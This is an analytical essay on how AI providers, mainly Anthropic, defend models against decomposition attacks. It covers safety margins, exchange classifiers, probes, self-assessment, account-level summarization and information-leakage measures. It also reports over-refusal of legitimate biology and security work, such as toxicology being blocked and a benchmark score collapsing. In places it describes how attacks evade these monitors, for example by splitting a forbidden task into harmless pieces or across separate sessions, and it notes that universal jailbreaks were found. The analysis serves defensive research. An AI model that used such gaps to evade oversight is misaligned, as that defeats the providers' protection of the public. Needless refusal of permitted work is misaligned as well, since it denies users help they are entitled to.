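An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Anthropic accepts that security professionals routinely do such work but blocks it anyway. The published list at least lets them find this out before they plan a project around the model.

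No classifier can sort every request correctly, so Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless. A request has to look "very clearly safe" to get through. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch, even though it knew this would frustrate users. It did so to let fewer harmful requests through, and because someone who jailbreaks the classifiers slightly may reach only the harmless requests in the margin.

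A system that judges each request separately can also counter decomposition by widening the margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and a forbidden task scores 0.95 when requested outright, while its pieces score between 0.3 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 stops the outright request but lets every piece through. A threshold of 0.5 stops some of the pieces, and 0.25 stops them all, even if no one notices that they are related. But a threshold of 0.25 also stops every honest request that scores above it. And if a piece scores no higher than everyday conversation, no usable threshold will stop it.

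Anthropic's classifiers had long blocked only a narrow selection of queries related to bioweapons. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and the models had become better at real scientific tasks, so it blocked almost all biology queries. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives a reason that applies directly to decomposition: sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks "look like ordinary research pursuits".

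Fable 5's safeguards are only partly piecewise. They check files, search results and stored memory as well as the latest message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes a two-stage system. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a trained classifier. The system then uses their combined result to determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic also keeps traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests. But the published categories describe kinds of task, and a user can read them without knowing what else Anthropic has on record about her.

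### Who pays for the margin

Suppose that 1,000 pupils ask the tutoring service for a sample paragraph and 50 of them mean to cheat. If the service refuses them all, it stops 50 cheats and turns away 950 honest pupils. People who want to build weapons are presumably a much smaller share of a model's users than cheats are of a school's pupils, so a wide margin turns away many more honest users for each attacker it stops.

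Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varies widely between users. Someone drafting a novel may never be blocked, while a biologist could be blocked on nearly every question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards also interfered with independent tests of the model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th.

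Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, but wrote that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development because it still blocked dual-use subjects such as toxicology. As an example of the work such a block can hinder, the company cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure whose development required scientists to isolate toxic components of snake venom.

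Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging more often. If Anthropic is right about the other models, the new classifier gives its users more false alarms while reducing uplift very little.

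Blocked requests can also cost users money. Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those its biology classifier catches, to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". This makes it more expensive to probe the classifiers for weak points, but honest users may also have to pay when the biology classifier blocks them by mistake. Anthropic limits the charge to the categories where it finds the fewest false positives.

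A fallback limits these drawbacks by still giving most users an answer, though from a weaker model. Providers can also change what gets blocked while still judging each request and answer separately. Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Blocks fell further in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, and Anthropic describes the safeguards as equally robust. These reductions suggest that much of the original overblocking came from imprecise classifiers and was not an unavoidable result of piecewise judgement.

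Penetration testers and most biology researchers still face the blocks. Their organisations can apply to Anthropic's verification programmes for access to Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. This access helps them, but it departs from piecewise judgement because the outcome then depends on who is asking.

### When the dangerous piece is an ordinary question

The main objection to piecewise judgement, which Sun and colleagues raise, is that a piece an attacker needs may be identical to an ordinary user's request. Anthropic makes much the same concession about high-risk security work, writing that legitimate and harmful cases differ by context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

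This objection still applies when a model does well on tests that use openly harmful requests. One of Anthropic's partners sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, some of them using one of 30 public jailbreak techniques. According to Anthropic, the model complied with none. This is good evidence that the classifiers recognise a harmful request, but a decomposition attack may not contain one.

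A rule that judges each request separately can still recover a little of the missing context from the request itself. For example, Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, which users normally receive. Defenders usually have the source code of their own systems and attackers often do not, so the type of file is a clue to who is asking. Anthropic admits that some people have innocent reasons to examine a binary, and the rule blocks them too.

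A more ambitious reply is that the provider does not have to stop every piece. If a task needs *N* pieces, and the attacker's chances of getting them are independent, the chance of getting them all is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N

Suppose the attacker is certain to get six pieces out of seven but has only a 5% chance of getting the seventh. Then *P* is 5%, and the six harmless-looking answers have gained him almost nothing. The provider can answer those six questions for everyone and refuse only the seventh.

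Sharma and colleagues used a similar model to estimate what their classifiers might achieve. Their most successful red teamer got detailed answers to six of the ten forbidden questions, so they assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed help with all N steps is then 0.6^N, or about 2.8% for seven steps and one in 27,000 for twenty. They offer the model as an illustration, since real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. The 60% also comes from questions that were themselves forbidden. The chance could be close to 100% for the harmless-looking pieces of a decomposition attack, and requiring many steps would then give little protection.

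The reply therefore depends on finding at least one piece that the attacker needs and cannot disguise or get elsewhere. It works best against novices, who typically cannot check scientific claims themselves or fill in a missing step. It works less well when another model can supply the refused piece, as in the pairings of strong and weak models that Jones and colleagues tested.

Fable 5's rules on software flaws follow this logic. Anthropic lets the model find some flaws, because defenders need to find them too. It blocks the model from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. It also blocks the automatic writing of exploits, since attackers can sometimes build these from public reports of a flaw. Anthropic thinks these two steps would add most to what an attacker can already do.

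Such rules need constant revision because the baseline, meaning what attackers can do without the model, keeps changing. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding it then, when no other tool could, the uplift would have been large. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same answer would give an attacker nothing new.

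## The case for judging the whole record

A provider that refuses only the key piece of a task must know which piece is key, and some tasks have no key piece. If each piece is something ordinary users also ask for, an attacker's requests differ from innocent ones only in how they fit together. The provider can then find the harm only by looking at the whole record.

A pupil's requests to the tutoring service can reveal much more together than separately. Suppose 1,000 pupils are studying Rome, and 50 of them mean to cheat and ask all seven questions. Of the other 950, 190 ask for the paragraph on land reform, including 10 who ask all seven questions. A classifier given only the request for the paragraph can't distinguish between the 240 pupils who make it, 21% of whom are cheats. A reviewer who sees whole histories can pick out the 60 pupils who asked all seven questions, 83% of whom are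 cheats. Refusing the paragraph would turn away 190 honest pupils, while acting on the histories would affect 10.

Better training would not close that gap, because the cheats and the honest pupils send the classifier the same words. The classifier can tell them apart only with more information, and the rest of the record is what a provider most readily has.

The record can also clear people of suspicion. A pupil who asks for a sample paragraph just after pasting in her own draft for comment looks less like a cheat than she would if judged on that request alone. Judging the whole record could therefore reduce both misuse and false alarms, whereas a wider safety margin reduces misuse but causes more false alarms. Still, ten honest pupils come under suspicion in this example, so judging the whole record is easier to defend if suspicion leads to a closer look and not straight to a ban.

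### Reading an answer in its conversation

The first Constitutional Classifiers read the request and the answer separately. In further tests, attackers got past them with exchanges in which neither half looked harmful without the other. In January 2026 Sharma and colleagues, with Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei as lead authors, described a replacement in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their exchange classifier first scores the request. As the model writes its answer, the classifier scores the new tokens in batches, each time with the conversation in view. The older answer classifier estimated the chance of harm from the answer's tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ alone. The exchange classifier in effect estimates

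*p*(*y* = 1 | *c*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ)

where *c* is the conversation so far, including the latest request, and *y* = 1 means that the exchange as a whole contains something the model should have refused. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops. The same sentence can therefore pass in one conversation and end the answer in another.

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack both designs. An attack counted as a serious failure if a single method got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The older design had 13 such failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. The researchers had set both to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations, so the exchange classifier's lower failure rate did not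 come from refusing more of them. It cost about 50% more to run, because a larger model had to read the answers.

These counts are small. If the two designs had been equally strong and failures had fallen at random across the queries, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time. The designs also guarded different models. The exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, while the older pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. The researchers doubt that this matters much, because they found in earlier work that a system's resistance depends mainly on its classifiers.

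Two later versions make the result more convincing and remove most of the cost. In the first, a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one. The cheap classifier never refuses anything by itself, so it can raise many false alarms without harming users. In the final version, a probe does the screening. It works from internal activity that the model has to compute anyway, so it costs almost nothing, and it passes about 5.5% of traffic to a trained classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

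*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier

A higher *z* means that harm is more likely. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The four designs compare as follows:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious failures | Attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
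| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Together, the three designs that read the whole exchange had 8 serious failures in about 993,000 queries, less than half the older design's rate. They also refused less real traffic, as one would expect if the context clears some users of suspicion, although the figures come from different periods. Anthropic ran the final version silently on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000.

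Building the probe raised a problem that any judge of a whole record faces. The training labels apply to complete exchanges, but the probe has to give a score after every token, including those written before anything harmful appears. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening paragraph and only one goes on to something forbidden. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers avoided this by giving the error at each token *t* a weight:

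*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z̄*ₜ′)

Here *z̄*ₜ is the probe's average score over the latest 16 tokens, and the sum covers all the tokens the probe scores in the exchange. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can let the opening paragraph pass and react when the forbidden part arrives. The averaging stops one odd token from ending an answer. In principle, a monitor of long conversations could work the same way, allowing early questions to be answered normally and reacting only once the record becomes incriminating.

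Paid testers may not be the strongest attackers. Nobody in the bounty programme found a method that got answers to all eight questions from either two-stage design. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find methods that worked universally against the version with two classifiers, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. This suggests that the programme's results overstate how well such systems resist well-equipped attackers, although the footnote does not cover the final version, which held up slightly better in the programme.

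The low refusal rate also applies to a narrow subject, weapons capable of mass casualties. In cybersecurity, where much work is dual use, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1. The model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's.

This evidence bears only indirectly on decomposition, because the testers wanted answers that were themselves forbidden. The results show that context helps a classifier detect a disguised violation, but not that it would detect several permitted answers that add up to a forbidden one. An exchange classifier also examines only one conversation, so it would miss an essay that the pupil splits between conversations on Monday and Thursday.

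### Letting the model rate its own conversation

A separate classifier is usually smaller than the model it guards and may not understand everything that model is doing. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead has the guarded model, Claude, assess its own conversations. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation, and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation.

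The assessment takes little extra computing because the model has just processed the conversation and still holds the results in memory. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the additional computing at under 2%. Users do not see the assessment, and it does not become part of the conversation that follows.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another model, so it leaves out any misuse that both missed.

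A false-positive rate of 1% is low for a method that helps people decide which conversations to read, but high for one that blocks them. If 1,000 conversations in a million are harmful, self-assessment would flag 780 of them along with nearly 10,000 harmless ones, so about 93% of its flags would be false alarms. Reviewers can work through the flagged conversations in order of priority, but blocking them all would cut off thousands of honest users.

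Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment for later review. 凤凰网 reports a test in which live blocking reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because each block showed them which request had failed and let them try another version. In normal use, the flags build up silently. Every night the system groups them by organisation and sends the safety team the accounts with several serious flags in a day. Anthropic gives up the chance to stop an answer before it goes out, which was a main advantage of piecewise judgement, but it avoids showing attackers which requests were flagged.

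Zhang and colleagues write that since June 2026 the method has revealed some misuse that no other method had identified. In one case, according to 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September it uncovered a group that was using Claude Code to automate investment scams built on fake relationships.

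Grouping flags is still a weak defence against decomposition across sessions. It works when many conversations each look harmful, because the flags accumulate against one account. But if neither the pupil's Monday conversation nor her Thursday one is flagged, the nightly grouping has no flags to combine. Decomposition is easier to catch within one long conversation, because the model rates the conversation again after every answer and may detect the essay by the fifth or sixth piece.

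How well whole-record judgement works will depend on how well the model understands the task, and the trend is favourable. Across four model sizes, according to 凤凰网, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. When Anthropic removed all examples of a given kind of misuse, such as fraud, from the training data, the model still caught more than 80% of the fraud. This matters for decomposition because nobody can list every harmful combination in advance.

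A model that reads context can also consider whether the work is authorised. An administrator can add a note to the assessment instruction saying that a team is authorised to look for flaws in a particular system. Claude then allows work on that system and continues to flag attacks on other systems. The note supplies some of the context about authorisation that a single request usually lacks, provided the administrator has checked the team's authorisation.

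O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment relies on the model to report an answer it has just produced. A small external classifier understands less, but it was not part of the conversation in which someone persuaded the main model to cooperate. O'Shei expects companies to use self-assessment alongside fixed controls that the model cannot bypass by arguing.

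This objection is weaker against pure decomposition, in which attackers don't have to persuade the model because it may properly give each piece, but it applies fully to attackers who also lie, as those in the 2025 espionage campaign did. If Claude believed that it was helping with legitimate security work, the conversation it later assesses still contains the same false story. Claude also learned to write these assessments from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it is likely to miss the same kinds of misuse that model misses.

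### Summarising an account's history

An account's full history can be too long for any model to read at once. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described a way around this in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. Anthropic had released a version of Claude that could operate a computer and wanted to find misuse that no single action would reveal. The paper's example is a request to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site's design, or might be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases, but thousands of clicks on advertisements do not look like design testing.

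Scores for individual interactions cannot easily show this difference. A classifier turns each interaction into a number, and a click on a button deserves a low one. A thousand low scores average out to a low score, and by then the system has discarded the details that would have shown what the clicks had in common. Sumers and colleagues therefore pass on a description of each interaction as well as a score. Their method has three steps:

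1. A model reduces each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens. This summary records what the user wanted and what happened as a result.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the types of use and their possible harms. The report cites representative interactions.
3. The model assigns the activity to a harm tier, which helps staff decide what to review first.

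The instructions describe known harms but also tell the model to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its list of harms did not cover. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour it found in real use was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. The researchers take this as a sign that Claude's other safeguards were working. It also means the method had been used on little serious misuse when they described it, and they call it early research.

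Anthropic's staff checked the first step by comparing summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. But an account report may draw on hundreds of summaries, and at that rate about 12 out of 300 would be too inaccurate.

Completeness raises a harder problem for decomposition. A rater who compares one summary with one interaction can tell whether the summary omits anything important in that interaction, but not which details will become important when it is read with the other summaries. For example, "The pupil asked for a paragraph on Roman land reform" is a complete summary by most standards. But if it omits that the paragraph follows point three of Monday's outline, the account report may miss that the pieces belong to one essay.

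Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that account reports are harder to check because they contain more abstract inferences. Staff first read the report. If they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. They found the reports "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns", but the post gives no error rate for them. The procedure is better at exposing false alarms than missed cases, since staff look further only when a report already seems worrying.

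A provider that judges the whole record can review only the activity within one account, and only the conversations it has stored. Some attackers use many accounts, such as the networks of fraudulent accounts described in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Some business customers also do not let the provider keep their conversations. Anthropic offers them monitoring that keeps the data in their own cloud, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). Kovacs's *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026) describes this monitoring as a way to spot misuse spread across many requests.

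### From suspicion to evidence

A judgment of the whole record may rest on only a vague suspicion. If the finding is just that an account's activity looks like fraud on the whole, the owner has little to answer, much as an appeal court has little to review when a jury bases its finding on "total concept and feel." Wrongly closing an account also does more harm than wrongly refusing a single request, because Anthropic's customer loses the use of the product rather than one answer.

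The reply is that reviewers use the summary only to decide where to look. Because the account report cites the interactions it relies on, a reviewer can open them and see whether they support the conclusion. Anthropic warns or bans the user only if the review confirms a violation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* also describes combining automated detection with human review. Self-assessment gives reviewers less information, but they can still check its one-sentence explanation against the conversation.

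Citations do not remove the problem entirely. The model that makes the accusation also selects the evidence, and may select interactions that support it. The random sample helps correct for this by letting reviewers see whether the rest of the account looks the same. But reviewers read the accusation before the evidence, which may influence how they interpret an ambiguous click.

How much a reviewer can establish depends on the kind of misuse. With a click farm, the repetition is strong evidence, because few honest users have a reason to click on thousands of advertisements. With the essay, a reviewer can confirm that the pupil asked all seven questions and that the answers fit together, but the ten conscientious pupils asked the same questions and got the same answers. If the service bans everyone whose record fits, it will ban them too. It could instead ask those 60 pupils to explain their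 essays to a teacher, which would take the ten honest ones a few minutes.

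## The case for measuring each piece and adding up what remains

Cheats and conscientious pupils get exactly the same help from the tutoring service, so a provider could measure the help instead of trying to tell the pupils apart. It would measure what each answer adds to what the pupil could have got without the service, then judge the total. If the seven answers mostly repeat the textbook, the total is small and the provider can leave the pupil alone, however suspicious her record looks. If the total is large, the service has in effect written the essay, whatever she meant to do with it.

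The legal counterpart of this approach is the method from *Altai*, in which a court filters out the parts of a program that copyright doesn't protect before comparing the rest. The approach keeps piecewise judgement's advantage of giving a reason for each score that others can check, and it also lets small contributions count together, as whole-record judgement does, but it needs a way to measure what an answer adds.

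### Measuring how much a questioner learns

Glukhov and colleagues measure the change in a questioner's confidence. Suppose the tutoring service may not reveal the answers to a marked multiple-choice quiz. A pupil who has no idea which of a question's four options is right gives each a 25% chance. She asks the service three general questions about Roman law, none of which mentions the quiz, and then gives the right option a 90% chance. She has learned most of what she needed, even though the service never answered the quiz question.

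The researchers call this gain impermissible information leakage and define it as

*L* = *p*(*a* | *h*, *q*) × log [ *p*(*a* | *h*, *q*) / *p*(*a* | *q*) ]

Here *q* is the forbidden question, *a* is its correct answer and *h* is everything the questioner has collected from the model. Her confidence in the correct answer is *p*(*a* | *q*) beforehand and *p*(*a* | *h*, *q*) afterwards. With natural logarithms, the pupil's leakage is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.25), or about 1.15. For a classmate who had revised and started at 85%, the leakage from the same three answers would be only 0.05. The formula therefore performs a kind of filtration. If the questioner already knew what an answer contains, her confidence doesn't change and the leakage is zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

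Multiplying by the final confidence corrects a fault in the ratio. Confidence grows ninefold whether it rises from 10% to 90% or from 0.1% to 0.9%, but a person at 0.9% still doesn't know the answer. After multiplying, the leakage is about 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The measure also ignores confidence in wrong answers. If the service's replies convince the pupil of a wrong option, her beliefs have changed a great deal, but the provider has no reason to be concerned.

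Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, keeping only those that a safety classifier flagged. A small attacking model could send up to six questions to a larger, guarded one. In the first version of the paper, with Mistral 7B attacking, average leakage on the biology questions was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for an established jailbreak method. The filters raised 0.34 flags per decomposition attack and 1.15 per jailbreak. On the chemistry questions, leakage was 0.48 for decomposition and 0.32 for the jailbreak, a difference that could be due to chance. The published version covers 744 questions and four guarded models, including one that had undergone training to remove hazardous knowledge, and decomposition still leaked more. All these models are now old, but a test that counted only forbidden outputs would have missed most of the information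 that leaked.

The researchers could read the attacker's confidence directly because the attacker was a model choosing from a short list of options. Nobody can read a person's confidence that way, and an essay has no list of options. To use the measure on real customers, a provider would have to estimate both numbers.

### When leaks add up

Suppose a provider keeps the leakage from every single answer below a limit, ε. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the expected leakage from *k* answers together, *I*ₖ, then satisfies

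*I*ₖ ≤ *k*ε + *d*₂ + *d*₃ + … + *d*ₖ

The limit ε must hold for the worst question anyone could ask and for every type of questioner the provider considers. Each *d*ⱼ measures how much answer *j* still depends on the earlier answers once the forbidden conclusion is fixed. If no answer depends on earlier ones in this way, every *d*ⱼ is zero, and seven answers that leak at most 0.1 each leak at most 0.7 together.

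The bound holds even if the questioner starts a new session for every question. The provider therefore gets a guarantee about the total without recording the content of the answers. It still has to limit the number of questions, because *k*ε grows with each one.

The *d* terms matter when pieces are informative only in combination. Suppose the secret is a single digit. One answer gives a random digit, and another gives the last digit of the sum of the secret and that random digit. Each answer alone is equally likely whatever the secret is, so each leaks nothing, and *k*ε is zero. Someone with both answers can subtract to get the secret, so her confidence in it rises from 10% to 100%. That is a leakage of about 2.3, all of it from *d*₂. Real tasks rarely split this cleanly, but a recipe without quantities and a list of quantities without ingredients come close. Adding up separate scores would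 miss most of the help in such cases.

Glukhov and colleagues compare their approach with the history of privacy research. Data owners used to remove names from a dataset and treat the rest as anonymous, until researchers showed that a combination of ordinary attributes could still identify someone. Differential privacy, a later framework, limits how much any one person's data can influence what the owner releases, typically by adding random noise.

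### The cost in useful answers

In the first version of the paper, Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple way to enforce the limit. The service gives its normal answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something useless, such as an empty reply. The probability is

*t* = min(ε / *L*_max, 1)

where *L*_max is the most that any single answer could be expected to leak. Suppose *L*_max is 1 and the provider wants seven answers to leak no more than 0.5 in total. If the *d* terms are zero, ε is about 0.07, and the service answers one request in fourteen. To allow sixty requests within the same total, it could answer only one in 120. Honest users lose the same share of answers as attackers wherever the provider applies this rule. The provider could spare them by applying it only to dangerous requests, but in a decomposition attack those are hard to pick out.

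A cleverer mechanism could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every mechanism that keeps leakage below ε. An honest user's gain *G* from an answer satisfies

*G* ≤ ε + inf (*H* + *I*_permitted)

*H* is what she would still not know about her own question if someone told her the forbidden answer. *I*_permitted is what the reply would teach an attacker about permitted conclusions, and "inf" is the smallest value of the sum across all the forbidden questions and types of attacker. A pupil who asks about Greek pottery can learn a great deal, because the answers to a quiz on Roman law would tell her nothing about it. If she wants to understand the point the quiz tests, she may be able to learn little more than the cheat can. The middle position is fair in the sense that it treats her and the cheat alike, but it does so by giving both of them less.

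### Similarity as a saving

Three computer scientists arrived at a similar subtraction when they tried to make copyright's comparison of works more precise. Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, measure how much easier it is to make the later work with access to the original than without it:

similarity = cost(*y* | *bg*) − cost(*y* | *bg*, *x*)

Here *x* is the original work, *y* is the later one, and *bg* is the background that anyone may use, such as facts, ideas and older works. The difficulty of producing *y* is the length of a computer program that produces it, plus the logarithm of the program's running time. If *x* doesn't help, *y* is equally difficult to produce with or without it, and the similarity is zero. If *y* is an exact copy, a very short program can produce it from *x*, and the similarity is close to the difficulty of producing *y* from the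 background alone.

No general method can compute the shortest possible program, so Scheffler and colleagues have each side submit the shortest one it can find. The plaintiff's program makes *y* using her work, and the defendant's makes *y* without it. The court runs both programs and subtracts one length from the other. The formula doesn't set a threshold, so the court must also decide how large a difference counts as infringement.

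This has the same form as uplift. In each case someone compares a result with access and a result without it, and gives both sides the same free material:

| Measure | Without access | With access | Free to both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | Tasks completed with the baseline | Tasks completed with the model | Books, search engines, weaker models |
| Leakage | Confidence before the answers | Confidence after the answers | What the questioner already knew |
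| Similarity | Cost of making the later work from the background | Cost of making it from the background and the original | Facts, ideas, stock elements |

In *Feist*, for example, the background includes every name, address and phone number in the state. Both programs have to pick the roughly 47,000 listings in Feist's directory out of that background, and nothing original in Rural's directory makes that easier. The difference is therefore close to zero, which fits the Court's ruling for Feist.

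Scheffler and colleagues report that their framework agrees with the courts in every case they examined. This is weaker support than it seems, because the copyright owner lost in all six rulings, including *Feist* and *Altai*, so none shows that the measure would identify a real infringer. The researchers also take the free background largely from what the courts had already found. Once a court has ruled that everything the works share is free, the subtraction has to come out near zero. The researchers acknowledge that they leave filtration to the courts, because it requires legal knowledge.

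*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has AI models do the filtering as well, for pictures. One model describes each picture's composition, colours and themes, and another removes what copyright does not protect. Three more then debate how similar the pictures are, and a final model sets a score, with infringement reported if the score passes a threshold. But the debating models see the complete pictures alongside the filtered descriptions, much as jurors see the complete works after a judge has filtered them. The main test also used people's similarity ratings for 4,000 pairs of pictures, so the system had to match the kind of overall impressions that filtering is supposed to correct.

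### A score that falls as the baseline moves

The measures so far need numbers that a company can seldom get. Anthropic published a rougher version in 2026, a draft scale for rating jailbreaks of its cybersecurity safeguards. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores:

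- *Capability gain*: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- *Breadth*: how many different tasks or targets it works on.
- *Ease of weaponisation*: how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into an attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could obtain it.

Scoring starts with capability gain. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. This works like filtration in *Altai*, where a court that has filtered everything out has nothing left to compare. Unreliable output also lowers the score, because if only some of the model's results work and it takes an expert to tell which, the attacker still has to supply much of the expertise.

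According to the trade news site IT Brief, Anthropic's examples range from a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, at CJS-4, to a textbook demonstration of a common database attack, at CJS-0. The Log4Shell example shows that the score depends on the date. A jailbreak that led a model to find this flaw in December 2021 would have brought a large capability gain. Because the baseline has since changed, the same jailbreak would bring no gain today and rates CJS-0.

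A provider that adds up scores over an account's history would therefore have to keep revising them, because an answer that added something in January may add nothing by June. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, describes a similar difficulty with fixed thresholds, since a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. In November 2026 the Forum proposed its own jailbreak rating. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, likens the rating to CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws.

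Measuring against other companies' models also creates a risk that no single score would show. Suppose five companies' models can all give the same dangerous answer. Each company can truthfully report that its own model adds nothing, because an attacker could get the answer from any of the other four. All five might then allow the answer, although an attacker would lose a great deal if they all refused.

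### Seven requests and sixty

A provider with good scores for each answer still has to choose how to combine them. Suppose the tutoring service scores every request from 0 to 1 by how much the answer contributes to a graded essay, and flags any pupil whose combined score exceeds 0.5. The cheat's seven requests score 0.1 each. Another pupil asks sixty innocent questions over the term, about spelling, dates and reading lists, and each scores 0.01.

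| Pupil | Requests | Score of each | Sum | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat | 7 | 0.1 | 0.7 (flagged) | 0.1 (not flagged) |
| Innocent pupil | 60 | 0.01 | 0.6 (flagged) | 0.01 (not flagged) |

Adding the scores flags the cheat, but it also flags the innocent pupil for using the service a lot. Taking the highest score, which is roughly what judging each piece separately does, flags neither of them.

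The innocent pupil's score of 0.01 may be entirely error. Scores cannot go below zero, so any error in scoring a harmless request makes the score too high. These errors cannot cancel out, so they add up for as long as someone keeps using the service. Overall-impression tests in copyright have a similar fault, because enough stock elements can make two works feel alike even when the later writer took nothing that belonged to the earlier author.

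Other formulas help only partly. If each score were an independent chance of harm, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, for the cheat and 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45%, for the innocent pupil. With a threshold of 50%, the service would flag only the cheat, but nine more spelling questions would put the innocent pupil over the threshold too. An average separates the two pupils clearly, at 0.1 and 0.01, but it falls when a cheat also uses the service for ordinary homework, as most presumably do.

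Filtration works better here. If the service treats any score below 0.02 as zero, the innocent pupil's total drops to zero and the cheat's stays at 0.7. But small contributions can be real, so the service needs evidence about how high a score must be to indicate help rather than error.

The service could also add up only the requests that belong to the same piece of work. The sixty questions concern many assignments, none of which would come near 0.5. The cheat's seven requests all concern the fall of the Republic, so they would still be added together. This is probably the best remedy, but someone has to read the requests together to decide which ones belong to the same work. The middle position then depends on judging the whole record, though for a narrower purpose.

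### When the selection is the help

A reviewer who uses filtration assumes that freely available pieces add nothing. If the school library contains every fact in the cheat's essay, the reviewer sets aside each fact and has nothing left to score. But the pupil received a dozen relevant facts chosen from thousands of pages and arranged into an argument, and choosing and arranging them is much of the work of writing an essay. Similarly, under *Feist*, a person can own the copyright in an original selection of facts that nobody owns separately.

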